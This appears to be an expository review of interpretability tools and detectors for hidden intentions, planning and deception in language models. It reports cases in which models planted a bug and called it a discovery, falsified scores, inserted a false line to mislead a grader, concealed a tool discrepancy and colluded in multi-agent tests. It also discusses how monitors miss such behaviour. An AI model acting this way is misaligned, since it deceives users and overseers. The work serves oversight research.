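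The largest change in Qwen3-8B after training was that it stopped naming bridges the probe couldn't find. The paper counts this as more honest reporting, but if the probe missed bridges the model actually used, the training made the model's reasoning less informative.

### The tool that returned 492

In the arithmetic experiments, the output followed the written value when it conflicted with the earlier one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which the output followed the earlier answer. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different result.

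Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later retrieved that answer instead of the tool's. Because NLA descriptions often contain made-up details, the researchers checked this proposed mechanism with an attribution graph, which splits activations into features and uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular output. This method doesn't use a language model to write descriptions, so it can't repeat an error the NLA made up.

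The graph showed features for "ends with 91" active on the original problem, before Claude had called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but attention drew more strongly on the earlier result. This supports the NLA's account of how Claude reached its answer, although an attribution graph only estimates effects. Removing the "91" features and checking whether Claude then reported 492 would be a more direct test.

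The descriptions also mentioned deception and awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that Claude noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Claude's number was right, unlike the tool's, but a user who had asked for a calculation with the tool would wrongly think the tool had confirmed the answer.

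### Rhymes and strategies

Rhymes are convenient for studying plans that span several words, because the last word of a line restricts the words before it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and found that by the end of that line, the model already represented possible rhymes for the next one, such as "rabbit". It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

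Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated this with Opus 4.6, whose NLA descriptions also mentioned a rabbit at the line break. To test whether this affected the second line, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". As with the edit from reward to penalty, they added the difference Δ between the two reconstructions to the model's activation h, at the line break only:

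h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push relative to the length of h. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

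The change at the line break affected a word several tokens later, so the activation there influences the ending. This is weaker evidence that the model plans the words leading to that ending, because the edit contained the word "mouse" and may have made the model more likely to produce it anywhere. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the intervention overrode the rhyme and didn't lead the model to plan a new one.

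*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a better test of planning, using Claude Sonnet 4.5's couplet about the marching soldier. The researchers swapped the J-lens direction for "fight" with the one for "light", and the second line then ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap changed the word before the ending too, as we would expect if the model had planned the ending in advance.

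Association could explain even this result. "Morning" often precedes "light", so adding "light" to an activation could make "morning" more likely without any plan for the end of the line. Making the same swap in ordinary prose, with no rhyme to complete, would test this. If "morning" became just as likely there, the rhyme experiment would be weak evidence of planning.

Another experiment tested a choice between two strategies. Sonnet 4.5 saw a series of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and read that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the lens, through words such as "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. Exchanging these representations between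 the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both directions.

This is good evidence that Claude uses the strategy as an intermediate conclusion, because the swapped words aren't the letters it outputs and "switch" has no general connection with B. The evidence would be stronger with an additional test on a series ending in B, where inserting "switch" should produce A. Claude had only one letter to write, so the experiment doesn't show that it can keep to a strategy over many steps.

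### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, make a much broader claim about planning. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict features of a whole response from a model's activations on the prompt. These features included the response's length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story and the answer that would follow an explanation. The probes could predict all of them to some extent, including on datasets they hadn't seen in training. Under the paper's definition of planning, any prediction clearly better than chance counts as evidence of it.

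This definition is too broad. Anyone who reads the prompts can predict that a request for a detailed history of Rome will get a longer response than a request for the capital of France. A probe could predict the same thing from activations that encode only the topic and the word "detailed". Likewise, a prompt for a story set at sea makes a whale more likely than a lion, even if the model doesn't choose the animal until it names one.

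Two of their other findings fit this explanation at least as well. When they asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better. They conclude that the models have limited awareness of their plans, but a model with no target length would also fail. They also found that predictions from activations during the response were accurate at first, got worse in the middle and improved again towards the end. They interpret this as a general plan, then local writing, then a return to the plan. But the middle of a response may differ most from the prompts they trained the probes on, and any prediction should improve as a story gets close to naming its animal.

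Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a linear probe to predict Llama 3.1 8B's answers from its activation at the last token of the prompt. They accepted a prediction only if the probe was confident enough to be correct about 90% of the time, and otherwise let the model write its reasoning as usual. On 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. For 83% of requests in a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, the probe was confident about whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those predictions were right.

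The probe was less accurate for longer responses, and it couldn't predict whether an answer would be wrong. Ashok and May think this is because the model would need knowledge it lacks. Sarfati and colleagues, however, could predict from the end of the prompt whether a forecast would be correct, with an AUC of about 0.76. Predicting a refusal is weak evidence of planning, because a harmful request makes a refusal likely before the model has computed anything.

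### Telling a plan from a forecast

Researchers can forecast an outcome from an activation that contains enough information to predict it, but the model has planned that outcome only if it represents the outcome itself and that representation influences the steps leading to it.

Sampling the same prompt many times shows how much the model could have decided before writing. The activations on the prompt are the same every time, so if ten stories feature four different animals, a probe that reads only those activations can at best estimate the probability of each animal, not predict which one a given story will feature. If all ten feature a fox, the model may have chosen a fox in advance, or the prompt may make a fox the obvious choice when the model comes to name the animal. A second language model that reads only the prompt would be a useful baseline. If it predicts the fox equally well,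 the probe's success is not evidence of a plan.

Beating that baseline wouldn't show that the model plans its length either, because activations can also reflect habits. A model may tend to write long answers about history without having a target length. Researchers could test for a plan by shifting the activations in the direction associated with longer responses and checking whether the opening changes. If the model were planning its length, it might introduce ten points instead of three. If it still introduced three but kept writing after the third, the direction might just make it less likely to stop.

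A stricter test would replace "fight" with "light" at the line break, leave later activations alone, and force the model to write "coming" where the swap would otherwise lead it to write "morning". If the model then chose different words and still ended the line in "light", the ending would not have depended on "morning". If the line went back to "coming fight", the swap had probably just made "morning" more likely, and "light" had followed from that word.

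## Using readouts to flag hidden intentions

Developers can't read every transcript a model produces, let alone every activation. To use readouts for safety at scale, they need a detector, which is software that checks the readouts automatically and flags the few transcripts in which the model may be hiding something. A detector's value depends on how many bad transcripts it catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

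Anthropic ran a detector of this kind while training Claude Mythos Preview. The detector flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card. The flagged transcripts included strategic manipulation, bypassed security, and rule-breaking while features for guilt were active. For example, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words like "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

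A percentile rule largely fixes the number of alerts in advance. If each feature's threshold is the 99th percentile of its values on typical transcripts, about 1% of those transcripts will exceed it, whether or not they contain misconduct. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% would exceed at least one threshold. Reviewers can use the rule to decide what to read first, but not to estimate how many transcripts contain misconduct.

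Developers also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. Suppose a user asks for fake customer records to test a database, and the readout contains "fake". The readout is correct, but the model isn't hiding anything, so an alert for hidden intentions would be a false alarm. A detector can raise many false alarms even if all its readouts are accurate.

### Two models with known flaws

Model organisms let researchers test a detector on models they know misbehave. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses two. The first was trained on invented documents that described particular cheats, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. After this training, it often cheated on coding tasks and also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chats, but not in coding tasks where it worked as an agent.

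Gurnee and colleagues compared four saved copies of the model: a clean baseline and one from the end of each training stage. They gave each copy 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They then counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared among the J-lens's top ten tokens in the middle layers.

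They did this at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" when they forced the response to begin with it, and over the first 20 tokens of the model's own response. The signal was strongest at "I". For a request to write a function that checks credit-card numbers, the baseline's readout there included "code" and "request", while the other three copies' readouts included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 requests, the baseline's readouts contained almost none of the deception words.

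The words were already common in the copy trained only on the documents. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then made them more frequent, and safety training made them less frequent, so their count followed the misbehaviour fairly well. But since documents about cheating were enough to produce the words, they may partly reflect a subject from the model's training rather than an aim it had when it answered the request. Training another copy on documents about catching cheats would help to distinguish these two explanations.

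Forty prompts are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the baseline had shown no deception words, the actual rate could be as high as 7%, because a detector with that rate would raise no false alarms on 40 prompts about one time in 20.

The second organism believes that the reward models that score its answers during training have particular biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It tries to satisfy these biases and conceals this from users. Gurnee and colleagues gave it three kinds of prompt: neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touched on one of the biases (a recipe for banana bread), and questions about itself. For all three, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of its responses. Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens didn't show either word in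 the organism.

This is a stronger result, because a correct answer to 17 × 23 gives no hint of a motive. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. The rest of the list was mostly words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot", so someone who didn't know the motive might have missed the two that mattered.

Nanda was also more impressed by the second organism than by the first. He suspects that broad misalignment like the first organism's has a prominent direction in the activations and is easy to detect. He doubts that such organisms resemble ordinary models, because narrow training may cause a model to represent its training subject all the time. An ordinary model with a rare bad goal might represent it only when an opportunity arises, so a detector that reads the start of responses to harmless requests would miss it.

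### Cases from audits before release

Anthropic's audits of its own models avoid this problem because nobody deliberately trained the misbehaviour. In one coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

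In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the scores. The readout included "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided on the edit. In a third case, the model had a second agent approve its action and then treated the approval as a person's. The readout included "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message.

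A careful reader could have caught the edited scores from the transcript alone. The readouts add evidence about what the model represented as it acted, which helps distinguish deliberate faking from a mistake. But these are selected cases, so they don't show how often "panic" or "fake" appears in readouts from sessions where nothing goes wrong.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave a more specific account of a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, short names that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and presented the line as a trick to mislead it, while the model's written output mentioned neither.

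The false line is suspicious by itself, and the descriptions suggest a motive for it. NLAs often confabulate, so the motive needs a separate test. Researchers could tell the model that the grader searches the code for macros and ignores all labels. If the model then stopped adding the line, it had probably been trying to mislead the grader. If it still added the line, habit would be a better explanation.

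### When "fake" isn't about the model's aim

In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent invited the model to search for anything it was curious about. The model searched for interpretability research, and the agent returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The J-lens readout at these results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently recognised the results as a prompt injection, so "fake" referred to them.

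The word "fake" referred to someone else's deception, but an alert on it would still have pointed to a transcript worth reading, because the model ignored the results and made up progress in interpretability instead. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, "honest", "truth" and "disclosure" appeared in the readout.

The two meanings can be hard to separate even with other tools. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature whose top words in the J-lens include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". It is active on hoaxes and April Fools' science papers, so it seems to detect made-up material. They also included "fake" and "fraud" in the list of words they used to count signs of deception in the cheating model. The same words could therefore come from a model that is lying or from one that has detected a lie.

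A word in a readout can also reflect the model's instructions rather than its intentions. In the Opus 4.6 audit, "hiding" appeared just before a tool returned a wrong value, when the model had nothing to hide yet. According to the system prompt, users couldn't see the tool's output, which probably explains the word. "Secret" appeared after the wrong value came back, and the model then replaced that value without telling the user. That timing makes "secret" better evidence of concealment, but it could still refer to the same instruction.

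An intervention can show whether readable concepts affect honesty. Gurnee and colleagues gave 27 long transcripts to Claude Haiku 4.5. In each, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one. The model had to write a short progress report. A grader scored each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real, and the average was 0.25.

The researchers then trained a second version of the model to write reflections on principles such as honesty whenever a question interrupted its work. Its score averaged 0.07, although nothing interrupted it in this test. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readout. Ablating the directions for 176 such words raised its score to 0.22, while the same ablation left the original model at 0.25.

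The readable concepts therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. This is good evidence that what the J-lens shows can affect whether a model deceives, but it concerns only concepts that made the model more honest. To find out whether "fake" and "trick" contribute to deception, researchers could ablate them in the cheating model and see whether it cheats less.

### Agents that audit with these tools

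Following up a suspicious readout takes time, so developers have begun to give readout tools to auditing agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to please reward models. The model had learned about the reward models' supposed biases from documents describing an invented University of Oxford study. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases.

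Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA mostly helped them connect odd behaviours to a single motive and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

The NLA had started as a copy of the audited model, so its own training may have given it information about the Oxford study. That could help in a real audit, but it means a description naming the study might not have come from the activation. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which favours tools that provide it. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. An NLA did raise the success rate when agents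 could search all of the training data.

The J-lens did almost as well as an NLA in a smaller comparison. Agents used one tool or the other to assess 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts, and a judge scored their answers and evidence out of ten. Scores were similar on four transcripts, but the J-lens agent scored lower on the other two. It scored 4.5 to the NLA agent's 10.0 on the transcript where the model gave an even number because its instructions rewarded even numbers, and 6.0 to 9.9 on the transcript with the unexpected reply in Russian. The correct answers came from the NLA study, which gave the NLA agent an advantage.

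In a broader test, run before either tool was available, agents often did better without reading activations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, then trained it not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

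Using ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

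Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good clues without helping the agent, because the agent sometimes barely used the tool, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't predict how well an audit that uses it will do.

Summarising an audit's results can also hide good evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and had an automated agent audit all five. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who also read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly.

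Summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the sabotage had little effect on averages over thousands of transcripts. Although that audit used no readouts, a detector that averages its scores across transcripts could fail in the same way. If misconduct is rare, reading the highest-scoring transcripts is better than averaging.

### Probes for deception

Developers who know what kind of deception to expect can train a linear probe to detect it. A common method contrasts a model's activations when it is told to be honest with its activations when it is told to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that such probes can perform well but can also fail in simple situations, for example by flagging honest responses.

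Researchers tried to build a single probe to detect every kind of deception, but this raised the AUC by only 0.032. Matching a different probe to each kind would have raised it by 0.108. This is an upper limit because they matched the probes after seeing the results, though experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could reach it if they knew the kind of deception in advance. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance.

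Natarajan and colleagues argue that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But a probe could recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie and still miss a model that deceives without being told to.

Tests on groups of agents show how much accuracy can depend on the setting. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) had four copies of a model work together, and in some runs they privately instructed two of them to collude. Probes trained on one set of scenarios averaged an AUC of 0.993 on new scenarios of the same kind, across four open models. The average fell to 0.729 when the agents had different roles and the probes could read each agent only once. In a card game where one agent secretly signalled the count to another, the average was 0.999, perhaps partly because the probes had seven readings per agent.

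They also used the J-lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. The readout just before the reply contained a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluding agents and for 33 of 100 agents given honest instructions in the same situations. Words for remorse were much more specific to colluders, appearing for 51 of them and only three honest agents.

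The instructions to collude could have produced some of these words directly. A more detailed example suggests that the readout also followed the content of the deception. One agent had to defend a biased hiring system by casting doubt on an audit of it. As it wrote, "misinterpret" appeared in its readout at the word "significance", and "biased" appeared at the word "outcome". Neither appeared in the honest version's readout when it read the same text.

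Probes need labelled examples, which nobody has for a tactic they didn't foresee. Molinari and Bettineschi mention an incident in July 2026 in which around 700 agents that OpenAI had deployed for an isolated evaluation joined an attack on the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. For such cases, they propose looking for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the group. This method needs no labels. It scored 0.921 on the main scenarios but only 0.519, close to guessing, when agents had different roles, because agents with similar roles also share concepts for innocent reasons.

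### Tests with a known answer

Some model organisms have a known answer, so individual readouts can be checked against it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the J-lens can predict, from the start of the model's turn, when the model will produce a marker. A score based on the words Anthropic chose had a median AUC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, but results ranged from 0.516 to 0.821, so a list that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

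A commenter on Nanda's review of the J-lens fixed an analysis in advance, then tested whether the lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when a model organism silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set beforehand. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance, but if chance is 0.5 on this scale, the whole interval is slightly above it.

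This is one commenter's result on one small model, but many larger studies lack the comparison with word counts. Denamganaï argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads just the transcript, but only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. If the transcript reveals the behaviour, a text classifier may detect it with much less compute.

### One bad transcript in a thousand

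Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare. Let b be the share of transcripts that are bad, d the share of bad ones the detector flags, and f the share of harmless ones it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad, and the detector flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are correct.

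The table gives the same calculation for other rates, including two from the collusion experiments. Those experiments didn't measure how often agents collude in practice, so the results only illustrate the effect of rarity.

| Rule for an alert | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Word for remorse (51% and 3%) | 51 | 2,997 | 2% |
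| Any collusion-related word (86% and 33%) | 86 | 32,967 | 0.3% |
| Two independent checks, each 90% and 1% | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| The same, but the second check repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The detector in the first row could still be very useful. Reviewers would find one bad transcript in every 12 flagged transcripts they read, compared with one in 1,000 if they chose at random. But if the developer automatically blocked the model at every alert, 92% of the interruptions would be unnecessary.

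A second check greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's, although requiring both to agree lowers the number of bad transcripts caught from 90 to 81. The second check only has to run on the 1,089 transcripts that the first one flagged, so one could run the J-lens on every transcript and the NLA, which takes more compute, only on those flagged.

The last row shows how much shared errors matter. If the J-lens flags a transcript because the model noticed a hoax, an NLA may well describe the same hoax in terms of deception. A check that doesn't read activations is less likely to repeat the mistake. For the planted kernel bug, reviewers could check the file's history. For the line about macros, they could change the grading and rerun the task.

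A high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false alarm rate. Suppose 1% of harmless transcripts score higher than every bad one, and all the bad ones score higher than the other 99%. The AUC is 0.99, but a threshold strict enough to flag fewer than 1% of harmless transcripts would catch no bad ones. Developers need to measure the detection rate at the threshold they intend to use, on the kind of transcripts the model will produce. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 harmless transcripts with no alerts.

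### Why a detector may stay silent

A detector can miss a hidden aim if it is applied to the wrong prompts or the wrong layer. Readouts from the cheating organism contained no deception words on prompts unrelated to coding, so an audit that used only ordinary conversation would have found nothing. For the model that pleased reward models, an NLA that read a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through named particular biases but not the motive that connected them.

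The J-lens ranks single tokens, so a plan whose main idea has no one-word name might appear only as a few common words. A detector that flagged those words would also flag many unrelated readouts.

Practice at a hidden behaviour may remove its readable signal. Opus 4.6 apparently deliberated before it planted the kernel bug, and "panic" and "fake" appeared in the readout as it did so. A model rewarded thousands of times in training for planting bugs might do it as automatically as Claude breaks lines. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring. Training a model against a readout can also make the readout less informative, because the model may learn to stop producing the signal without changing the behaviour.
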